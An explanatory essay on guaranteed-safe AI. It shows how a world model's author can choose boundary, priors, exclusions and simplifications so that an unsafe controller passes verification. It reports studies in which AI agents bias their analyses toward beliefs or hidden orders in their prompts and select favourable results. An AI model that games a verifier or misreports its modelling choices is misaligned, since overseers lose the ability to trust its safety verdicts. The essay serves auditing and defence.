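# Auditing the assumptions in world models that AI writes for guaranteed-safe AI

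## What does a guaranteed-safe AI system rest on?

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety that give an AI system a mathematical guarantee, either a proof that it will stay within stated limits or an upper bound on the probability that it will break them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) named the family and called for AI developers to show that a design is safe before anyone relies on it, as makers of aircraft and nuclear plants already must. AI developers mostly rely on testing instead, which can find failures but doesn't prove that none are left. For example, ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users got round its precautions within a day of its release.

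The guarantee rests on three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable, often an upper limit on the probability of harm. A verifier is a procedure that checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model and returns a verdict of pass or fail. The world model's author may be an engineer, a firm or another AI system.

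For example, a dam operator might want an AI controller to work the spillway gates. The safety specification might be that the probability of water running over the top stays below 1 in 10,000 in any year. The world model has to describe how rain upstream becomes inflow, how quickly the reservoir rises, how long a gate takes to open and how often a level sensor fails. The verifier combines the specification and the world model with the controller and computes an upper bound on the risk. If that bound is 0.4 in 10,000, the controller passes.

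The operator now knows that the controller is safe on the modelled river. Whether it is safe on the actual river depends on how well the model matches it, which no step of the proof establishes. This is what Dalrymple and colleagues mean when they define the guarantee as holding "relative to" a world model. Without a world model, a verifier could still check rules about inputs and outputs, such as that the gates open whenever the sensor reads above 40 metres, but it couldn't establish anything about floods. So although the controller can remain a black box, Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to allow for more than can really happen.

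### Six levels of world model

World models differ in how much anyone can trust them. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of getting one by how much safety each would give if it worked:

- Level 0: there is no world model. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and in how the developers built the system.
- Level 1: a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect.
- Level 2: a machine-learned system that generates probabilistic causal models. People test it by checking whether it gives enough credence to particular models that humans have made, such as those in the scientific literature.
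- Level 3: one or more probabilistic causal models, possibly written with the help of machine learning, that human experts in the field have audited in full.
- Level 4: models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law, meaning coarser descriptions that still cover whatever the detailed physics allows.
- Level 5: again no world model, this time because the specification must hold in every possible world.

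A single system can mix levels. For example, the dam's gates and sensors might get a Level 4 treatment, but the people who live below the dam will not.

Engineers have written world models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, and Dalrymple and colleagues think writing them by hand gives the best understanding of what a model assumes. They doubt that this approach will be enough for an AI system that deals directly with human users, the world economy or a fragile ecosystem. They suggest that large language models could write the world models for such systems as probabilistic programs.

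A probabilistic program is ordinary code with random draws in it. For the dam, a short one might draw each day's rainfall from a distribution, compute the inflow, draw whether each sensor works, and record the highest water level of the year. After a million runs, the share in which water went over the top is an estimate of the yearly risk. Church was an early language for such programs, and later projects used language models to translate everyday descriptions into programs that can call physics simulators and planners, as *Probabilistic Physics Digital Twin for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) recounts. *Probabilistic Programs of Thought* (2026) lists further systems in which language models write programs for Stan, ProbLog and PyMC, three other probabilistic programming tools. The work on one of these systems, RefineStat, proposed ways to restrict the output to well-formed probabilistic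 models, but a well-formed program can still omit something important, such as half the river's catchment.

Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that an AI-written program could reach Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how far people audit it. The same code might therefore move from Level 2 to Level 3 after experts have gone through it, so what they look for matters a great deal. Dalrymple and colleagues single out predictive accuracy as the difficulty with this method. In that discussion, they do not raise the possibility that an AI author might favour one verdict over another.

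### What the author does not know

Under the framework, a world model should include two kinds of ignorance, because no author knows everything about a river. One is Bayesian uncertainty, which an author can express in numbers. The author starts with a prior, the probabilities given to unknown quantities before using the data at hand, and revises it as data come in. The world model itself can be one of the unknowns. In *Language and Experience* (2025), an agent playing video games keeps a probability distribution over many small programs, each a guess at the rules of the game. It weights each program by its prior probability and by how well it fits both the events so far and the advice other players have given in words. Computing this exactly is usually infeasible, so practical systems approximate it.

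Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty to which the world model's author has no grounds to assign a probability. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to handle it, mainly for human behaviour, by listing possibilities without weighting them. The world model specifies a set of ways a person might act, and the verifier must find the system safe under each.

The two treatments can lead to opposite verdicts on the same facts. Suppose the staff of a second reservoir upstream of the dam might one day release all their water at once, and the controller would then fail to prevent overtopping in 5% of cases. If the author puts the chance of a release at 1 in 1,000 a year, it adds 0.5 in 10,000 to the risk, and the total of about 0.9 in 10,000 still passes. If the author instead lists the release as possible without giving it a probability, the worst-case risk is at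 least 500 in 10,000, which fails.

The model may also be wrong, and the paper gives a formula that accounts for this. Let ε (epsilon) be the highest probability that the model is wrong at any one time step, given that it has been right so far. The chance that it is right for one step is at least 1 − ε, and for n steps at least (1 − ε)^n. If the verifier has proved that a controller meets the specification in the model, then the controller meets it in reality with at least that probability.

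With hourly steps, a year at the dam has n = 8,760. If ε is 1 in 10,000, the chance that the proof carries over for the whole year is (0.9999)^8,760, or about 0.42, which is too low for a guarantee. If ε is one in a million, the chance is 0.991. That still leaves almost a 1% chance that the proof fails to carry over, about 87 times the limit the operator set. To reduce that chance to 1 in 10,000 a year, ε has to be about 0.0000000114, or one wrong hour in 88 million hours, which is ten thousand years. The model has to be this accurate even if the controller never lets the dam overtop in the model.

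The arithmetic is sound, but no river has ten thousand years of gauge readings, so an ε that small can only rest on further assumptions. The formula also fits some mistakes much better than others. If the author forgot the upstream reservoir, the model is wrong about it in every hour of every year, so the small ε was never correct. Dalrymple and colleagues would add a monitor that checks the running system for signs that the model is inaccurate and switches to a backup controller if it finds any. Such a monitor should catch a badly modelled gate within days, but it probably won't catch an error about the worst storm in a thousand years until that storm comes.

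### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding an attempt to build the tools for guaranteed-safe AI. The programme began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple and runs to the end of 2027, with a budget of £59m according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Its first thesis had two aims. One was to show that frontier AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. The other was to build agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through a "gatekeeper", a system that lets an output through once a verifier has approved it.

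Both plans have changed. In November 2025 the agency dropped an £18m strand that was to develop specialised machine learning for the workflow. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models were improving faster than expected, so many of the abilities the money was meant to buy would soon arrive by default. Nora Ammann, who had by then succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, wrote the second version of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI: Programme Thesis* (May 2026). In it she moved the £18m to open-source tooling that fleets of AI agents can use to write and check formal models and proofs. She also judged that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper had become "less likely", and turned the programme towards making society more resilient.

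For now, ARIA's work in this area is mostly on cybersecurity. The agency cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems. By November 2026 it was backing eight new projects with £22m to test whether AI can help prove that production-grade software and hardware are secure. It also keeps a rolling call open for more teams, who must state their threat models and assumptions clearly.

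Software is easier to model than rivers because its behaviour already follows rules. It still needs a world model, but instead of describing rainfall, the author has to specify what inputs the program will receive and what an attacker can and cannot do. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI: Cybersecurity* (2026), the call for proposals that led to this work, acknowledges that a specification may be incomplete, that a threat model may omit real attack paths, and that assumptions may fail in deployment. In response, ARIA has an independent red team try to break each verified system at the end of every eight-week cycle.

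The same call argues for using AI in the process on the grounds that speed from AI does not require trust in AI. This is right for proofs, because a checker of a few hundred lines can confirm a proof whether a mathematician or an untrustworthy machine found it. Nobody has a checker like that for world models. This fits Ammann's statement in the new thesis that, as verification scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". She wants tools that help people audit both, partly by revealing hidden assumptions. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a letter to prospective applicants, Ammann (2026) called getting specifications and assumptions right for a real system, at scale, "genuinely hard".

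### Critics, and the reply to them

Dickson (2024), an early critic of the framework, argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail, but their proof did not cover the landing or even a defective transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so perfect code would still leave the other four fifths. Dickson also doubted that anyone could model the threats people worry about most, because predicting what a new virus does to a human body would require simulating the whole body for years.

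That last point is overstated. Dalrymple and colleagues do include ambitious examples, but one of their near-term examples is a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which doesn't require simulating a body. *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) raises an objection that is harder to answer. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, told an audience of researchers that with this framework "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world, and he would rather they spent that time asking directly what could go wrong.

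Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this and gave three answers. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a less certain model gives a weaker guarantee. Second, an AI system could take over by carrying out elaborate plans only if the world were predictable enough to plan in, and a world that predictable can be modelled. Third, every method of making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world that may be false, and "a world model simply makes these assumptions explicit". Regulators and others can then dispute them, as they do in other safety-critical industries.

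The third answer is the strongest. Developers who rely on tests also assume that the test inputs resemble what the system will meet in use, and often nobody writes that assumption down. The second answer raises a problem for auditing. If only a very capable AI can model the world well enough, such an AI will probably write the model, and people will be auditing something they couldn't have written.

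Making an assumption explicit also doesn't show why the author made it. Suppose the dam has two rainfall records. One covers the forty years since the gauges became automatic, and the other goes back 110 years, with patchy readings and one enormous flood. A hydrologist could defend either, because the short record is cleaner and the long one has more extremes. The author tries both, finds that the controller passes only on the short record, and writes "forty years of automatic gauge data, for consistency of measurement." This entry states the assumption openly and gives a respectable reason for it, but leaves out the run on the long record.

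Using the forty-year record is harder to catch than falsifying data. It is a permissible assumption, meaning a modelling choice that the rules allow and a competent reviewer would accept, whether or not it is the best one, so an inspector has no false statement to refute. If the author had instead deleted a wet winter from the record, an inspector with the original gauge log could find the falsehood, and the author would have no defence. A world model's author makes many permissible assumptions in drawing its boundary, setting its priors, excluding behaviours and simplifying its dynamics, and can bias them all in the same direction. To notice, an auditor would have to know which alternatives were open and what verdict each would have produced.

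## How can permissible assumptions turn an unsafe verdict into a safe one?

An author's choices of boundary, priors, excluded behaviours and simplifications can each lower the estimated risk while the AI system stays exactly the same.

This example uses a second dam, with invented figures. An AI controller works the gates, and the operator requires the yearly probability of a flood to be at most 0.001. A careful reference model gives 0.0040, four times the limit, so the controller fails. In that model, every flood begins with a storm that drops more than 300 millimetres of rain in three days. The yearly chance of such a storm is 0.008, and half of these storms end in a flood (0.008 × 0.5 = 0.0040). An author can lower the estimate to 0.00067 by making four permissible choices, and the same controller then passes.

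The proof would be correct in both cases. In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues formally define a safety specification as a function whose inputs are the AI system's policy and the world model, not the real river, and whose output is a number between 0 and 1. The world model is also a function, which assigns to each state and action a set of probability distributions over what happens next. An author can therefore change the output by changing which states exist (the boundary), how the distributions spread probability (the priors), which possibilities belong to the set (excluded behaviours) or how finely the model distinguishes states (simplifications).

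### Where the model ends

Two towns lie below the invented dam. The upper town is five kilometres away and has high banks. The lower town is 40 kilometres away, where a tributary joins the river, and it can flood after a release that the upper town's banks hold easily. In the reference model, half of all floods reach only the lower town. If the author draws the model boundary at 20 kilometres, the model excludes those floods and the estimate falls to 0.0020.

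Let U be the event that the upper town floods in a given year, and L the event that the lower town does. The reference model estimates P(U or L), and the narrower model estimates only P(U), which can never be larger. Leaving out any place, year, group of people or kind of harm likewise either lowers the estimate or leaves it unchanged. The narrower model has no variable for water in the lower town, so nothing that happens there can violate the specification, and the proof, though correct, doesn't cover that town.

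The lower town may even end up in more danger than before. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how learned models lead to unsafe decisions, points out that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes a model predicts too optimistically. A model that ends at 20 kilometres leaves out any harm that an early release of water does further downstream. If the developers then retrain the controller on this model, the controller will probably release water early more often, and the true risk could rise above 0.0040 while the estimate falls.

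Reviewers accept boundaries because every model has to stop somewhere. Dalrymple and colleagues write that a world model need not be complete, and that the right level of detail depends on the specification and the use. Deciding how far downstream to model is routine, and guidance on dam-breach studies from FEMA, the US emergency management agency, has a section on it. The narrow model's author might write, perhaps correctly, that flood waves flatten as they travel and that survey data beyond 20 kilometres downstream are poor.

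The framework's definition requires the model to cover all effects relevant to the specification, but a model that omits the lower town can still meet this requirement. This is because Dalrymple and colleagues also express the specification in terms of the world model. If the model contains only one town, the operator can only write a specification about that town, and the lower town is irrelevant to it. The requirement rules out this omission only if somebody writes the specification before the model, in words that refer to the actual valley, such as "no flooding of any home between the dam and the sea".

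**Time.** A model also has to end at some date. Reservoirs gradually fill with silt, so a dam that is safe in its tenth year may not be in its fortieth. An author could model ten years because the operating licence runs for ten years, and leave out the period of greatest risk. At Yucca Mountain, the proposed US nuclear waste store, regulators applied their radiation limit for 10,000 years, although some important exposures might come only after several hundred thousand, according to Physics Today's *Court Rules Against 10 000-Year Radiation Safety Standard at Yucca Mountain*. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the 10,000-year period in 2004.

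**Actors.** Some people in a model respond to events, while others are treated as a fixed part of the background. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example that people may drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they are used to them, and a safety record from the early years would then stop being a good guide. On the river, a few years without floods might encourage families to build on low ground. If an author takes the population from the last census, every number has an official source, but the model leaves out the decision to build there and the people who would live in the new houses.

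**Causal chains.** Within the region and period, the author must also decide how far to trace consequences forward and causes back. If the model stops when water enters a street, it omits the harm done when a flooded substation cuts power to a hospital. If it doesn't trace causes back far enough, it may miss that the storm filling the reservoir can also cut power to the gates. Suppose a gate fails once in 100 attempts in calm weather and once in 10 during a great storm. A model that treats gate failure as independent of the weather and uses the calm-weather rate understates the chance of failure during a great storm by a factor of ten.

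Engineers have made a similar assumption about the Maeslant barrier, a pair of floating gates that closes the waterway to Rotterdam during storm surges. *Assessing Unaccounted Events and Their Possible Impact* (Waasdorp, 2025) describes how the barrier's reliability analysis treats a failure to close as independent of the storm. This is defensible because the barrier rarely operates in a full storm and there is little data on how it behaves in one. Wind and waves might make failure more likely, but the forecasting system is less likely to decide wrongly against closing when the storm is severe. Ignoring this dependence could therefore bias the estimate in either direction, and the model alone can't show which.

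Problems outside a verification boundary are easier to find in software, because anyone with a copy of a verified program can try to break it. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities that formal verification missed in two cryptographic libraries. Nine were in unverified code, and one of these caused real decryption failures in the Signal messaging protocol. The other four were in the verified specifications and proofs, so an auditor needs to look inside the boundary as well.

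In the second case, ten AI agents wrote a file-compression library and proved it correct in Lean, a proof-checking language. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that another AI agent attacked the library with 105 million test runs and found no memory errors in the code that the proofs cover, but two bugs elsewhere. One was in the part that reads archive files, for which the library had no theorems. The other was in Lean's runtime, which every Lean proof assumes to be correct. A user who knew only that the library was "verified" would have had no reason to distrust the archive reader, although nobody seems to have limited the proofs' scope to get a safe verdict.

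### How likely the rare events are

The yearly flood probability is the sum of the chances of a flood at each amount of rain, weighted by how likely that amount is. For a dam, the data stop at the amount of rain where floods begin, so the weights for heavier rain come from a prior.

Suppose two rainfall curves fit the gauge record equally well. Both put the yearly chance of a three-day storm above 200 millimetres at 0.02. Beyond that they differ, with r as the rainfall in millimetres:

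- Heavy tail: P(more than r) = 0.02 × (200/r)^2.26
- Light tail: P(more than r) = 0.02 × e^(−(r − 200)/70)

At 300 millimetres, the heavy-tailed curve gives a probability of 0.0080, as in the reference model, and the light-tailed curve gives 0.0048. If half of these storms still end in a flood, switching to the light tail multiplies the flood risk by 0.6, which brings it down to 0.0024. The ratio between the two curves grows with rainfall and is more than three at 400 millimetres.

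Forty years of gauge readings would hardly help to choose between the heavy and light tails. The chance of no storm above 300 millimetres in that time is 73% under the heavy tail and 82% under the light one. An author who began at even odds and learned only that no such storm had occurred would end at 53 to 47 in favour of the light tail. The estimate would then be about 0.0031, and the controller would still fail. To reach 0.0024, the author has to put all the prior weight on the light tail from the start, and a reviewer who compares the light-tailed curve with the record will see a good fit.

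The Maeslant barrier is again a real case for comparison. Its engineers use a fault tree, a diagram that combines the failure probabilities of components into one for the whole system. Waasdorp found that the dominant path to failure involved the software that controls the dock doors. That software's failure probability depends on which reliability class someone picks for it, under an estimation method that other researchers have criticised as unreliable. When Waasdorp moved the software up by one class, the computed probability of a failed closure fell by a fifth, from 0.7 to 0.56. Neither number is the barrier's actual failure rate, because the engineers account for human repairs afterwards.

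### What cannot happen

An excluded behaviour is an action or event within the boundary that the model treats as impossible or out of scope. In the reference model, 30% of floods happen only if a human operator makes a mistake, such as overriding the controller and holding the gates shut for too long. If the author assumes that operators follow the manual, the model excludes those floods and the estimate falls to 0.0028.

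In a model with probabilities, excluding a case sets one term of a sum to zero. If the model lists possible behaviours without probabilities, the verifier takes the worst one, and removing behaviours can only make that worst case less severe or leave it unchanged. More generally, the 2021 paper *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* defines an assumption as a restriction on a system's unknown states and models, and a pass under the assumption covers only the cases that remain. If the verifier is exact, removing cases can turn a fail into a pass but never the reverse.

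A world model has to exclude some behavior. If it let operators do anything, they could open every gate and flood both towns even in dry weather, and no controller would pass. *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (2021) warns that checking a system against a more general environment than it will meet can lead to overly pessimistic results and spurious failures. A reviewer who knows this will expect a list of exclusions and may welcome a short, sensible one.

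According to the same paper, however, engineers rarely document such assumptions in full. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, adds that operational assumptions and limits on admissible behaviour often stay outside the world model. An auditor who reads only the dam program might find no trace of the operator, because leaving out a person requires no code. Some assumptions do leave a trace, such as the failure probability of exactly zero that Waasdorp found for several events in the Maeslant fault tree. Without clearer documentation, Waasdorp could not tell whether differences between similar components were intentional.

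Researchers in formal verification have tests for bad exclusions. If ψ is the assumption and φ is the specification, the verifier checks "if ψ, then φ", which is true whenever ψ is false. Suppose ψ is "the operator answers every alarm within ten minutes". A controller that sends a thousand alarms a minute makes ψ false, so it meets the combined requirement whether or not φ holds. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) rules out assumptions that the system can trivially falsify, and recommends restricting the environment as little as possible.

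Assumptions can also contradict each other. No behaviour then satisfies them all, so the verifier has nothing to check and finds no failure. *Approaches for Software Verification of an Emergency Recovery System for Micro Air Vehicles* (2015) describes inserting a deliberately false statement after each assumption to detect this. The verifier can reach that statement and report it as false only if some behaviour satisfies the assumptions before it, so a missing report means they have ruled out every behaviour.

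The dam model's assumption that operators follow the manual would pass both tests, because operators can follow it and the controller can't stop them from doing so. The assumption is consistent and plausible, but it removes 30% of the floods from the model.

### When a simplification is innocent

Every model replaces detailed dynamics with coarser ones, and many of these simplifications do no harm. Dalrymple and colleagues give a condition for the harmless kind, which they call a sound abstraction: the coarse model must allow everything that the detailed one allows. Let f be one step of the detailed model, g one step of the coarse model, and a the relation that links each detailed state to its coarse counterparts. They write the condition as

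f∘a ⪯ a∘g

where each side reads from left to right. Taking a detailed step and then coarsening the result must never lead anywhere that coarsening first and then taking a coarse step could not also lead.

A pass then carries over from the coarse model to the detailed one. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) requires that any counterexample in the original system have a counterpart in the abstract model. So if the verifier finds no flood in the coarse model, the detailed one has none either. Under the probabilistic version of this condition in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026), the original system meets its specification with at least the probability computed for the abstract model.

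One simplification that meets the condition divides the reservoir's water level into bands. The coarse model records only that the water is between 38 and 39 metres. In the detailed model, the chance that it rises above 39 metres in the next hour is 1% from the bottom of this band and 6% from the top. The author gives the coarse model the whole range from 1% to 6%, and the verifier uses the value that is worst for safety. *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) uses intervals like these and requires them to contain the probabilities of the original system. The coarse model may now raise false alarms, but it can't understate the flood risk in the detailed model. Using the average, 3%, would be equally simple but not sound, because water at the top of the band is twice as likely to rise above 39 metres as that figure implies.

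The coarser time step in the dam example fails the condition because the detailed model allows a flood that the coarse one does not. The reference model uses hourly steps. On one day, water flows into the reservoir at 800 cubic metres a second for three hours and at 100 a second for the other 21. The gates can release 500 a second, so during the burst the reservoir gains 300 a second, or 3.24 million cubic metres. If it has room for only 2 million, water goes over the top. If an author switches to daily steps, the model uses the day's average inflow of 187.5 cubic metres a second, which the gates can release, so it shows no flood. In the reference model a fifth of the floods come from such short bursts, so the switch multiplies the calculated risk by 0.8, giving 0.0032.

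The author could have made the daily model sound by applying the peak inflow of 800 to the whole day. But the reservoir would then gain 26 million cubic metres instead of 3.24 million, and the model would show floods on many harmless days. The author can therefore defend the average as more realistic, which it is on most days.

Another repair keeps the average but adds a proven bound on its error. *Order-Reduction Abstractions for Safety Verification of High-Dimensional Linear Systems* (2016) notes that reduced models are typically approximations, which are sound abstractions only if their error has a guaranteed bound. If the model's author proves that the daily model never puts the water more than 30 centimetres too low, the verifier can treat the dam as 30 centimetres lower than it is, and a pass on the daily model then establishes a pass on the hourly model.

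Checking soundness does not rule out the other three routes, because it compares a coarse model with a detailed one rather than with the river itself. If the detailed model omits the lower town, a sound abstraction of it will omit the town too. The check also requires a detailed model, and an AI system that writes the daily program directly may never have produced one.

### The four choices together

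The example assumes that the effects multiply, which gives the following invented figures. The operator's limit is 0.0010.

| Choice | Reference model | Author's model | Factor | Result if used alone | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 0.0040 |
| Boundary | Both towns | Upper town only | 0.5 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |
| Prior | Heavy-tailed rainfall | Light-tailed rainfall | 0.6 | 0.0024 | 0.0012 |
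| Excluded behaviour | Operators can err | Operators follow the manual | 0.7 | 0.0028 | 0.00084 |
| Simplification | Hourly steps | Daily steps | 0.8 | 0.0032 | 0.00067 |

No single choice or pair of choices makes the controller pass. It passes once the author has made the first three, and the fourth, the daily time step, adds enough margin to make it look comfortably safe. Together, the four choices change the estimate from one flood in 250 years to one in about 1,500. A reviewer who tests each choice separately against the reference model will find that none changes the verdict, and may approve all four for that reason.

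How much the author gains in practice depends on how far the choices remove the same floods. If they overlapped completely, with the other three removing only floods that reach just the lower town, the total would stay at 0.0020 and the controller would fail. The choices must overlap somewhat, because the four cuts add up to 140% of the risk. Multiplying is a middle case, in which each choice removes the same share of the floods the others leave as it does of all floods.

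A sixfold reduction is small compared with the gap found at the Maeslant storm surge barrier. Its designers had to keep the probability of a failed closure below 1 in 1,000. *Optimizing Storm Surge Barrier Performance* (Mooyaart, 2025) reports that a 2003 reassessment put it at about 1 in 10, a hundred times higher. Two assumptions explain much of the gap. The designers had used a single failure probability for all the software, while the later analysts gave each software task its own. The lowest possible figure for one task was already higher than the designers' figure for all of them. The designers had also assumed a high-standard safety organisation, which the Dutch agency running the barrier had not set up. The agency decided that the original target could not be met and relaxed it to 1 in 100.

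Mooyaart does not suggest that anyone chose these assumptions to make the barrier pass. In 2025 Waasdorp examined events that the barrier's analysis still left out or treated too simply, and estimated that including them could raise the probability of failure tenfold or cut it by up to half. These gaps could therefore make the estimated risk too low or too high, whereas all four choices in the dam example lower the estimated risk.

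## Do AI systems select the assumptions that favour a result?

An AI system could end up making one-sided choices like those of the dam model's author in three ways. Its training may have rewarded world models that pass the verifier, someone may keep only the best of its many drafts, or its prompt may contain a belief or a wish that influences its choices.

If a developer trains an AI system to write world models and rewards it whenever the verifier returns a pass, training strengthens whatever habits tend to come before a pass, such as choosing light-tailed rainfall curves or setting a boundary at 20 kilometres. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the system planning to deceive. Chat assistants offer a precedent. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) recounts earlier research that traced part of these assistants' habit of agreeing with users to training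 on human ratings, because the raters had rewarded agreement over correctness. A verifier is much harder to fool about a proof than a human rater is, but it doesn't check the assumptions behind the proof.

If training halved the typical estimate but left the scatter between drafts as in the calculation below, the share of drafts that pass would rise from 1% to 12%. A more capable author wouldn't necessarily be less biased. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes an analyst who can't find the truth from one who lets something other than the evidence shape the conclusions. Rewarding drafts for passing would produce the second kind of analyst, however skilled.

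### The best of many drafts

Keeping the best draft can produce a pass even when no draft is biased. Suppose an AI system writes many honest models of the dam, each with its own defensible choices, and their estimates scatter around the reference value of 0.0040. Assume that the logarithm of the estimate follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.6, which puts about two thirds of the drafts between 0.0022 and 0.0073. To pass, a draft has to come in at 0.0010 or less. In standard deviations from the centre, that is

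ln(0.0010 / 0.0040) / 0.6 = −1.386 / 0.6 = −2.31

A normal variable falls that low with probability 0.0104, so a single draft has about a 1% chance of passing. With n independent drafts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − 0.0104)^n, which is 10% for ten drafts, 65% for 100 and more than 99.9% for 1,000.

Suppose an operator has an AI write 100 drafts of a world model and submits the only one that passes. The operator has falsified nothing and the AI had no bias, but the errors in that draft all happened to favour passing. Without the 99 discarded drafts, a reviewer can't tell whether the operator selected this draft or asked for only one and got lucky.

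The chance that at least one of 100 drafts passes depends heavily on the scatter. It is about 1 in 5,000 with a standard deviation of 0.3 and 99.8% with 0.9. Experience with human modellers may be a poor guide to the right standard deviation. Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI “Errors”*, had AI models repeat an experiment in empirical research that 164 human teams had done, and the AI results were distributed differently from the human ones.

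Drafts from one system also resemble each other, so 100 of them offer less variety than 100 independent drafts. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much pairs of statistical models overlapped in their methodological choices, on a scale from 0 to 1. The typical overlap was 0.70 for pairs from OpenAI's coding agent Codex and about 0.45 for pairs from human teams. An operator could get more varied drafts by changing the prompt or using several AI systems.

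Statisticians call the same problem p-hacking, which means trying one analysis after another until one gives a statistically significant result. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) studies a version in which a researcher tunes a language model's prompt and settings. In one task, models classified peer reviews from 2020 as written by humans or by AI. The true share of AI reviews was presumably zero, since the reviews predate public chatbots, but some settings still gave an estimate of 3% or more.

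Their remedy is to commit to the whole procedure in advance and then run it on the first suitable AI model released afterwards, so that nobody can tune the procedure to that model. In tests on 20 models, this would have blocked about 73% of the successful hacks. The dam's operator could likewise fix the prompt and the number of drafts, then have an AI system released later write the final world model. That would stop most drafts that favour the result by luck, but it wouldn't help if every AI system tended to choose the short, clean rainfall record.

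*An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, offers another remedy. It combines a log of the agent's whole search with a final test on data the search never used. The log would show the 99 discarded drafts. The final test would be of little use for a dam, because ten years of held-back data have only a 4% chance of including a flood, even at the reference rate.

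### Agents with opposite beliefs

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) tested whether a belief stated in the prompt is enough to bias an AI agent's choices. They gave agents the same data and question and varied only a short paragraph about the agent's beliefs. For example, one agent played a scientist who wanted much tougher immigration laws, and another played a scientist who wanted them relaxed. Both used survey answers from about 152,000 people to work out how immigration affects public support for welfare. Other pairs disagreed about whether coffee is good for health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health and whether the balance of gut bacteria affects body weight. Every prompt told the agent to analyse the data rigorously, and none asked for a particular result.

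Each agent ran ten rounds of ten analyses, which could differ in the variables, countries, years or statistical method. It saw the results of each round before planning the next, and at the end it picked one of its 100 analyses to report. There were 20 agents for each belief on each of the four questions, which produced 160 reports.

On immigration, agents on the two sides reported effects that differed by an average of 2.0 percentage points of welfare support for each extra percentage point of immigrants, in the direction of their beliefs. Human research teams with opposing views differed by 2.8 points on the same survey, so the agents reproduced 72% of the human gap. The other three questions showed the same pattern. The gap in statistical significance, measured by z-statistics (an estimate divided by its standard error), was much larger for the agents (5.7) than for the human teams (0.6).

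Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, so that any link with welfare attitudes could only be chance. The two sides still reached opposite conclusions, though the gap of 0.8 points was smaller than on the real data.

Most of the reports passed review. An AI reviewer, built on a different company's model from the one that wrote the reports, passed 137 of the 160 (86%), and the gaps above come only from those 137. People with PhD-level training in statistics reviewed a sample of 40, and a majority of the three reviewers passed 31 of them (78%). The human figure is somewhat uncertain, because individual reviewers often disagreed and on average passed only 69%. The reviewers judged whether "a competent applied researcher could defend this analysis", which is nearly the definition of a permissible assumption. Both the AI and human reviewers saw a summary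 of the chosen analysis and nothing about the other 99.

Because the agents logged everything, Miao and colleagues could trace when the bias arose. In the first round the two sides got almost identical results, but the gap widened as they explored further analyses. Analyses that measured immigration by the share of residents born abroad tended to find negative effects, while those that used migration flows tended to find positive ones. The odds of using flows were about twice as high for the pro-immigration agents. The gap widened again when the agents chose which analysis to report, because each side chose one that favoured its belief more than the average of its last round did. Both exploration and selection contributed substantially to the gap on all four questions.

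The agents' notes suggest how this happens. Two agents with opposite beliefs ran nearly the same simple regression and got small negative effects. The anti-immigration agent recorded them as a consistent finding. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had distorted the estimates and added controls for them. Adding controls was sensible, and a good statistician might have done it whatever the first result had been, but the agents were biased in which results they found suspicious.

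An auditor with the same logs could compare the reported analysis with the ones the agent did not select. Miao and colleagues propose an "m-value" that measures how extreme the reported analysis is relative to those alternatives.

### Belief and instruction

Other experiments found that belief has much less effect. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses with four language models. The analyses tested whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and whether ideology and policy positions are more closely linked among people who watch TV news. An AI auditor read the full transcript of each run and passed 67% of the runs.

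The prompts ranged from a sceptical one, which described the hypothesis as probably false, to one that ordered the agent to maximise the evidence for the hypothesis and not disclose that order. The share of runs that declared the hypothesis supported differed between these two prompts by 34 percentage points on TV news and 66 on programming. These gaps partly reflect the orders, so they don't measure the effect of belief alone. Bertran and colleagues found only a modest difference between agents prompted to expect the hypothesis to be false and those prompted to expect it to be true. The auditor rejected 57% of the runs under the strongest orders and 23% of the neutral ones, so the gaps narrowed but remained.

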